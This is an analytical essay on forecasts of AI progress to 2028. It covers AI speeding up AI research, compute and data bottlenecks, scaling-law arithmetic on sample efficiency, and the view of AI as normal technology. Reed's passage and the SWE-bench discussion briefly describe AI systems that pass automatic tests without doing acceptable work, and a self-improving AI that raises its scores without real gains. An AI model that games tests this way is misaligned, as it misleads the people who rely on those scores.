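If experiment compute keeps growing as it did before, research labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up. Cotra assumes a speed-up of two to three times, a range that allows for uncertainty about its size and AI's share in it. This requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so labour must keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates, with great uncertainty, that the present speed-up requires about ten times as much labour.

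In this calculation, tenfold labour means researchers who do everything, from thinking to typing, ten times faster. They would get far more done than ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits the calculation surprisingly well.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Kwa (2026), a personal view that others at METR disagree with, starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. If each line is as good as before, several standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This result is compatible with a tenfold increase, but supports it much less strongly than the staff reports do.

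Controlled experiments have not settled whether AI tools speed up software development. METR's first experiment, using data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why a second experiment with newer tools gave unreliable results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the experiment underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not accurately time developers who ran several agents at once.

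### What agents cannot yet do on their own

Tests in which AI agents do the research themselves give much less support to the feedback argument. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both. A second model running in different software failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, but the design avoids the usual problem of testing research ability on tasks that a program can score.

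The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar weakness when it tested agents on research without internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful components of their methods all resembled ones already in the literature.

These failures are consistent with METR's assessment, since METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. People who supply good ideas can still make faster progress if agents write the code and run the tests. But the work that remains limits the speedup. If engineering took 80% of a project's time and AI reduced that to zero, the project would go only five times faster. For progress to accelerate further, AI would also have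 to take over choosing ideas and interpreting results.

It is unclear whether this is about to happen. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" to METR that suggested significant autonomous contributions could come soon. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already attributes only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction to humans, though such a percentage could count a minor choice the same as one that shapes a whole model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, rates the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also date from the middle of 2026. Newer models did better at designing evaluations in METR's November tests, but still not well enough to be useful.

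### Whether scarce computing power will slow the loop

Researchers have to train models with a new algorithm to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) quotes a researcher interviewed by METR who described work at Anthropic as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". In the strictest version of the objection, extra research labour is useless without extra compute, so automating the researchers would barely speed up progress.

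Davidson replies that this version is already wrong, because more labour has roughly doubled progress while growth in compute has not accelerated. A bottleneck could still appear later. Some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, and progress would then slow if companies could not keep making those runs larger. Davidson considers these later bottlenecks the most plausible kind.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether compute really stayed on its old path. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this is different from the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes it cheap to write and test ideas, a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

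rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by a factor K and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, progress becomes K times faster, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to additional compute. In Cotra's model, if experiment compute grew by the same factor as labour, AI would need to multiply labour by only two to three, instead of four to nine, to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

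Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, without direct evidence of how the company used its chips. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than before, and rapid growth in total spending does not show that it did. Another weakness, which Barlark reports and Tadepalli acknowledges, is that each additional chip may cost more than the last, either in money or in lost sales. If that cost rises about two and a half times with every doubling of research compute, AI's share returns to 80%.

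For a two-year forecast, AI's share matters less than whether the chip supply keeps growing. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips or money in 2027 would slow progress considerably, even with much better AI researchers. On Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times as fast, so a compute shortage would weaken the feedback but not stop it. If labour is a poorer substitute for compute than the formula assumes, the gain from more labour levels off.

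Supporters of the feedback argument answer that better researchers need less compute for each discovery, because they choose more informative experiments and abandon bad ones earlier. Their best evidence is that METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and twelve months is only half of the two-year period. A shortage of suitable training data could also limit the feedback, even with plenty of chips.

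### *AI 2027* and its authors' later forecasts

The best-known forecast based on this argument is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists the forecaster Eli Lifland as a member. In the scenario, AI development goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he put the chance at 50%, was already 2028.

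Kokotajlo then moved his forecast later, and by August 2025 his median date for AGI was the end of 2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

During 2026 the dates moved earlier again. One milestone the group now forecasts is an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the summer, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened timelines only slightly. It relied less on METR's time horizons and more on extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need,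 or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

METR's assessment then caused a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. At this milestone, a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, there will be AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

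They calculate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
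| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness for research per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic supplied the figures on automated tasks, its staff reported their own speed-up, and the 1.7-fold estimate depends on METR's guess about AI's share. If that share were Tadepalli's 44%, the estimate would be about 1.4-fold.

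The February 2027 date also moved later when the authors added the assumption that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is equivalent to doubling in a year, the growth assumed in the last row of the table of paces above. Two uncertain estimates six months apart are very little evidence for a rate of acceleration, and a small error in either would change the rate greatly.

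Others found METR's assessment persuasive but did not go as far as the group did in its conclusion. Davidson thinks the evidence for continued acceleration "could go either way". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown in development, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

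## The view that the quality of training data sets the pace

Some forecasters think the supply of good training data does more than chips or algorithms to determine what AI systems learn and when. On this view, AI became very good at programming and mathematics because those subjects offer an enormous amount of material to learn from, and it will stay weak at other work until somebody produces similar material for that work. Even a Superhuman AI Researcher would need training data for its successors.

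Von Werra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, attributes the uneven abilities of language models to gaps in their training data. Early models could suggest recipes and summarise news articles, which are common on the web, but could hardly program or do mathematics. Their programming improved once developers used more data from sites such as GitHub, which hold finished programs along with every revision and the discussions around them. By von Werra's count, GitHub has 28 million public projects and gains more than a billion saved changes a year. For mathematics, developers searched the web again for university exercises and other good sources. One of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on up to a trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) of mathematical text, some of it synthetic. Models are further behind in experimental science, where published papers report the results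 but leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to them.

"If we had superhuman data, we would train superhuman models by now," von Werra writes. The history is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it, because code and mathematics also have many tasks whose answers can be checked. But checking answers also produces data, because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own successful attempts. This may explain how GPT-6 Astra could help solve open problems in mathematics, which had no human solutions to copy.

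### Quantity, quality and coverage

A developer can be short of data in quantity, quality or coverage, a distinction that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) credits to Herbie Bradley. Quantity means more data of a kind the developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means data that shows the same skills performed better. A developer with many ordinary solutions to mathematics problems might pay experts to write careful step-by-step ones, or throw out the worst. Coverage means data on skills that are missing from the collection. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one.

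The quantity of data is already a problem for pretraining. Text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Over two years, that is 6% more text for 16 times as much compute. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) assumes that high-quality text, not compute, now limits pretraining. Developers can use spare compute to repeat or reword the text they have, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that this brings diminishing returns as models grow. Rewording stopped helping at about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far below the size of the leading models.

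Much of the wider argument about data quality is about which tasks the data covers. In AI research, for example, developers have plenty of code but far fewer records of a good researcher deciding which experiment to run. Forethought thinks that RL still generalises poorly, meaning that practice at one task does little for others. If that continues, automating AI research may require separate training tasks for most parts of the job, or recordings of researchers' screens as they work. A data shortage could then delay the feedback loop before it properly begins.

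### How developers teach a model a new skill

RL does not remove the need for data, even though the model produces its own attempts, because training can only reinforce successes that happen. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes many attempts at one task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all have the same score and the model learns nothing from them.

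Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding on each attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a one in a hundred chance of success, 500 attempts will almost certainly include a success. If the chance is one in a million, even a thousand attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including one. The developer can raise the model's chance of success by first training it on demonstrations of people doing the task. Once the model succeeds occasionally, RL can make it succeed more often.

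Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argues that this is why AI companies pay experts for so many demonstrations. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) cites job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. The companies are looking for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. These experts complete sample tasks, explain their reasoning and write rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer). Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Together, the data suppliers earn billions of dollars a year.

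OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury. Forethought also notes that Scale AI, another supplier, has moved from crowds of casual workers to credentialed experts.

RL environments take expert work too. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, describe what it would take to train an AI to replace an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running. The environment would have to test whether the AI's systems keep working when a part fails, resist attackers and cope with growing demand. A script that checks whether the system works once, under controlled conditions, would miss all of this. They argue that such environments need months of full-time work by specialists. The three write for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial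 interest in this conclusion.

They also point to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which used more training compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, whereas GPT-3 could write essays, translate and program. The main difference was that AlphaGo Zero had learned from Go games and GPT-3 from human language.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) relays an account from Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one observed failure in a leading model. Reed finds it hard to believe that companies will reach superintelligence this way. But a thousand engineers working at that rate could correct about 100,000 failures in two years. So teaching skills one at a time could still produce rapid progress if companies know which skills they want and can find people to teach them.

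### How much more data models need than people

Patel's main evidence is that people are more sample-efficient than AI systems, meaning they need less data to become competent. If people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, 16 hours a day, they take in roughly 200 million words by age 18. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

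*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words, while Llama 3, an older model from Meta, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many.

People also learn physical skills from much less data than AI systems do. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of seeing and moving, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so this implies something like a hundred million to a billion hours of driving. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots still cannot do complex, open-ended work even though companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations.

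The driving comparison is less clear than it looks because a self-driving system has to run on a computer that fits in a car. This limits the size of the model, and smaller models generally need more data. A fairer test would be to train a large general model on years of video and games, then try to teach it to drive in 20 hours. No company has shown that it can do this, so some of the difference is probably real.

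Patel doubts that sample efficiency has improved much in recent years and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data instead. If so, a model's many skills are poor evidence that it could quickly learn a new one.

### How much data larger models could save

Bigger models need less data to reach the same performance. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps a model as large as a brain would learn as efficiently as a person.

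Patel answers with a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes.

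Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model has the lowest error possible for its compute, so making it very slightly larger and giving it proportionally less data should leave the error unchanged. This is true when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The error from limited size is therefore b/a times the error from limited data, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. With unlimited parameters, the error from limited size disappears. The model can then reach the same L with less data, D′, as long as

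B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The best-known constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, come from the 2022 paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the language model Chinchilla. They give a saving of about 8.5-fold, which Patel rounds to ten. With that saving, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens would still need nearly 12 trillion, about 59,000 times as many as a person hears and reads by adulthood. A 20-fold increase in parameters, from 5 trillion to the brain's 100 trillion, would reduce the data needed only about 4.5-fold.

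Later researchers have revised the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the equation itself is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data, which is exactly the situation in Patel's calculation. They replaced it with

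L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

and cut the prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The new exponent k cancels out of Patel's calculation, because it applies equally before and after the change in model size. Only the new values of a and b affect the result. Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, fitted both equations to an existing set of runs called Farseer and to runs of their own.

| Training runs | Equation | a | b | Largest possible saving in data |
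|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original constants | Without k | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| Chinchilla, re-estimated | Without k | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Farseer | Without k | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14-fold |
| Farseer | With k | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Meta's own | Without k | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1-fold |
| Meta's own | With k | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

Patel's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the exact constants, but it assumes that the starting model is compute-optimal. Developers often train smaller models on much more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues mention models with 2,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual compute-optimal rule. More of such a model's error comes from its small size, and with the original constants the possible saving rises to about 200-fold, which is much larger than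 Patel's figure but still far short of 50,000-fold.

Better training methods can also save some data. Kim and colleagues tried to get as much as possible out of 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to be close to Patel's estimate of the number of words in a human childhood. With standard methods, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the models worse because they fitted the training text too closely. Much stronger limits on parameter values prevented this, and averaging the outputs of several separately trained models helped further. With unlimited compute, the best recipe was projected to match the standard one using 5.17 times less data. In a separate test on mathematical text, the improvement was 17.5-fold. Even if the 17.5-fold saving multiplied with the 8.5-fold saving from unlimited parameters, which nobody has shown, the total would be only about 150-fold.

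A more basic weakness is that L measures how well a model predicts text. People are much worse than leading models at guessing the next token, but they can learn a job from a few weeks of instruction. The equation gives the amount of data a larger model needs to predict text as well as a smaller one. As models grow, the amount they need to learn a new job could fall faster or slower than that.

### Whether the comparison with people is fair

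Critics of the comparison, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), say that people don't start from nothing. A newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular senses and muscles, while a language model starts as random numbers. Amodei suggests that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so comparing it only with a childhood makes models look less efficient than they are.

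Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained brain. It contains about three gigabytes by Patel's count, of which only 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. Evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and each person then does the equivalent of training during life. This is a good answer to the idea that humans inherit most of their knowledge, but it also means that a much better way of learning exists and is simple enough for a genome to specify. Researchers might find something like it, which could quickly remove the data limit.

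Patel's other reply seems stronger. Even if pretraining on trillions of tokens only makes up for what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should need no more teaching than an educated adult to learn a new skill. Somebody who can already program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Yet AI companies still pay for huge numbers of demonstrations and tasks to teach pretrained models new skills.

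Others object that the count of 200 million words leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Patel puts the total with sensory data at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, though the figure depends heavily on how sight is converted into tokens. This reduces the difference from a model trained on 100 trillion tokens to between several hundred-fold and ten-thousand-fold. Patel doubts that the extra data matters much, because blind and deaf people receive far less of it and have the same general intelligence. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same argument. It also considers whether children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore and ask about. This could in theory account for the entire difference, but the paper finds that what they actually choose is not especially informative.

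*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on what children hear, using transcripts of videos from the lives of children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less on word meanings and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. The speech children hear is therefore not so rich that any learner would do well with it. But the transcripts leave out what the children saw, so the experiment cannot separate the value of sight from the value of a better learning method.

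A further objection is that models already learn quickly from their prompts, and Amodei points out that they adapt very well to whatever is in a context of a million tokens. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build environments to teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training models on one checkable skill after another would be pointless if a human-like learner were close.

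Amodei answered that Anthropic's aim is not to cover every skill. The first GPT model, trained on a narrow range of text, generalised badly, but GPT-2, trained on a broad range, could do tasks it had not been trained to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by, in effect, fitting a line. Amodei expects RL to generalise better too as developers extend it from mathematics contests to a wide variety of tasks. He told Patel that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to others.

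Reed is unconvinced, and wrote in May 2026 that companies should have been able to show much clearer evidence of this after well over a year of heavy RL. Newer models were better at designing evaluations in METR's November tests, but that doesn't settle the question. Training on other tasks may have improved their judgement, or developers may have trained them on similar work. Outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they usually can't tell which explanation is right.

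### The claim that most of the data does not exist

Reed makes a stronger claim than Patel, arguing in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most kinds of work, the records a model would need to learn from do not exist. Better sample efficiency would not help, since even a very efficient learner needs some data.

The internet is full of writing about work, but most of it is description, commentary or advice. Programming is unusual because the code is both the product and the record of the work. No equivalent collection shows how people closed investment deals or conducted negotiations. Reed compares training a language model for most jobs to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

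To show how much this matters, Reed imagines trying to build today's coding systems if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses this would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks AI companies are in roughly this position for most other tasks.

Reed argues that simulations would not solve the problem, because a company needs to know whether success in the simulation means success in the world. Even in programming, the people who maintain real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre might score higher and higher on tests without getting much better at anything outside it.

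Reed adds an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose to buy, and nobody knows these preferences in full until people act on them. No simulator, however intelligent, could reproduce that information, because it does not exist yet.

Reed concludes that most of the missing data will come from the use of AI systems in real businesses. An AI company could sell its systems to firms in an industry, persuade them to share records of what worked, and train the next model on those records. Or it could enter the industry itself, for instance by building factories and having the workers wear cameras. Both approaches take time and money, so fully automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields.

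Reed admits that parts of this are guesses, and the claim that the data does not exist seems too strong for many office jobs. Companies store emails, drafts, support requests and document revisions, often with some record of the outcome, so the problem for these jobs is mostly access. Reed also expects the owners of such data to gain bargaining power, which assumes that they have something worth selling. The claim that the data does not exist is more convincing for work that people do in conversation or with their hands, and for decisions whose results take years to appear.

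Another reply, from Forethought, is that learning algorithms generalise well even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to master both games. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, began with text and now also handles sound and images. Automated researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient algorithm on tasks available inside a data centre, then use it to learn other jobs from as few examples as a person needs. Forethought thinks companies could gather those examples in a few months.

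Reed doubts that researchers could recognise the best learning algorithm without a wide range of real problems to test it on. They would have some such problems, because AI companies do AI research and software development every day. But it is unclear whether an algorithm that learns those well would also learn to manage a factory. The reply also depends on automated researchers making the discovery first. If they made it in late 2028, little time would be left in the two-year period to collect data and train models for other jobs.

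### What this view implies for late 2028

People who hold this view expect the fastest gains where developers can generate data by having models attempt tasks and checking the results, as in programming, mathematics and much of the engineering in AI research. They can accept the whole trend in METR's time horizons and still doubt that it applies to other work, because METR's tasks are mostly ones whose results can be checked in this way.

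AI systems should improve next at skills that companies can pay experts to demonstrate, roughly in order of commercial value. By late 2028, they could be very good at common kinds of financial models, contracts, securities filings and reports. The gains would probably be uneven. A system might handle a standard company valuation better than most analysts but fail on an unusual one that no expert had demonstrated.

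Poor sample efficiency would not make such systems unprofitable. A company pays once to teach a skill and can then use it in billions of sessions, so it can afford training that would be far too wasteful for one person. Patel expects automating common tasks to be very valuable, but thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. In June 2026, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028, largely because AI would make them more useful.

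Progress should be slower in laboratory science, robotics, management and negotiation, where useful records are scarce or results take a long time to appear. If Reed is right, progress in these fields will depend on how quickly organisations start using AI for this work and how much data they are willing to share.

The clearest evidence against the view would be a system that became competent at an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction as a new employee gets, even though its developer had built no demonstrations or environments for that job. It would also count against the view if developers spent less on expert data while their models kept gaining new skills, unless the developers had found a way to generate the same data themselves.

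## The view that ordinary work will change more slowly than test scores

Some forecasters expect test scores to keep rising fast but think most work in 2028 will still look familiar. They argue that an AI system left alone with a real job is much less competent than its scores suggest, and that organisations need years to reorganise around a new tool. Either claim could be true without the other. A company might make little use of a very capable system, or get a lot of value from one that needs constant supervision. These forecasters often also mention the shortage of records of real work, but their view does not depend on it.

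### Ege Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's essay on expert-built training environments and now works at Google DeepMind, discussed timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is above 50%.

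They disagree mainly about the feedback loop. Erdil sees a 10% to 20% chance of a software intelligence explosion in the next three years, in which perhaps ten years of progress would happen in six months. He thinks the evidence does not justify a higher estimate.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If we treat full automation and better-than-expert AI as the same event, although they differ slightly, Erdil's figures imply a chance of about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. A falling annual chance makes sense if the feedback loop will either speed up progress soon or turn out to be too weak to do so.

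Erdil expects a lot to change quickly even without an explosion. By 2027, he expects AI systems to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Erdil has long expected skills that people find easy, like handling objects, to be harder to automate than mathematics, because evolution spent so long refining them. A robot that folds laundry as fast as a person would therefore be a considerable advance.

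Erdil's dates have also moved a long way. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, Erdil's median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063, compared with 13 years for Cotra and four for Kokotajlo. Erdil now expects full automation, which is if anything a harder milestone, more than twenty years sooner.

Other experts gave similar odds a year ago. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments on its own. The panel expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by then, which would be a large change for an economy but would leave most work to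 be done without AI.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who leads a team at Princeton that studies how to evaluate AI agents, developed the best-known version of this view with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In what they call "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread through the economy at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, because people have to build products around it, learn to trust them and change how they work. They still allow for very large effects, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

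Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, restated the position in a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers. Narayanan argued that the framework is correct unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argued that even then, no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The talk also predicted that future jobs will be radically different, with people and AI achieving more together than either could alone.

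Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, so someone could accept the framework for ordinary technical progress and still agree with Kokotajlo about 2028. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published four months after the talk, is evidence about recursive self-improvement. The claim about milestones is harder to reject. Even if an AI company built a system tomorrow that could do any office job, employers would still have to give it access to their records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and find enough computing power to run it.

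Narayanan and Kapoor are much more confident than Erdil that people will keep an advantage. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In the same article, they and the *AI 2027* forecasters agree that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness, and that AI may still regularly fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade. The two groups disagree about the size of the gap. The *AI 2027* forecasters think some benchmarks, including ones METR used for its first time horizons, are good evidence of how close AI research is to automation.

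### How scores can rise faster than usefulness

In an RL environment, a repair to a software bug counts as successful as long as it passes the tests. A company employee with the same bug may know that one large customer relies on the faulty behaviour, or that a colleague is about to replace that part of the program. Much of this context isn't written down. The employee then has to judge how much of the code to change, and whether the bug is worth fixing at all. Months later, the repair may turn out to have made the next change harder.

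The tests measure none of this, so RL does not reinforce it. If clumsy repairs pass as often as clean ones, training does not favour the clean ones. A developer could add more measures to the score, but slow results are difficult to train on however well the developer measures them. A test suite runs in minutes, but if a decision takes three months to show its effects, two years allow only eight rounds of trial and error. A company can run many trials in parallel only if it has many real projects to run them on.

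Maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests on SWE-bench, the finding Reed used to argue against simulated training. At that rate, a model that passes the tests on 80% of the problems would produce acceptable changes for only a little over 40% of the problems. The comparison is a bit unfair to the model, because maintainers also reject changes that people wrote, and a rejection usually starts a round of revisions that the benchmark does not allow. Even so, the finding makes it hard to assume that a solution is finished because it passes the tests.

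The way researchers choose benchmark tasks also makes progress look fast. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that it, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. Models will therefore tend to solve these tasks within a couple of years, while the tests mostly leave out harder or vaguer work that nobody expects models to do soon.

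The same note reports that horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. For some work, length may not be the right measure of difficulty. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed at it, although longer jobs should generally pay more.

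These differences are large, but on an exponential trend they amount to a limited delay. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At METR's rate since 2023, one doubling every 4.3 months, it would reach today's software horizon in about 23 to 29 months. At one doubling every seven months, it would take three to four years. The lag supports the forecast of slower change by 2028 only if AI systems are also improving more slowly at such work, or start even further behind in most jobs than they do at using a computer.

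### METR's tests of judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues selected judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research but that no program can score. The models did poorly in absolute terms, both at designing evaluations and at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the move towards more creative evaluations was welcome and that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was unsurprising.

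The trend gave the other side more support, since the grades for the best designs had risen to "borderline" within a year. That improvement is hard to project over another two years because the grades are a few verbal categories with no measured distance between them. The step from borderline to useful could take months or several years. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

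Judgement is also hard to measure because somebody's opinion has to serve as the standard, and experts often disagree about what makes an evaluation useful or an argument good. Graders might well mark down a model with better judgement than their own. That is unlikely to explain the present results, but it could make this kind of test less informative by 2028.

### Real tasks inside OpenAI and Google

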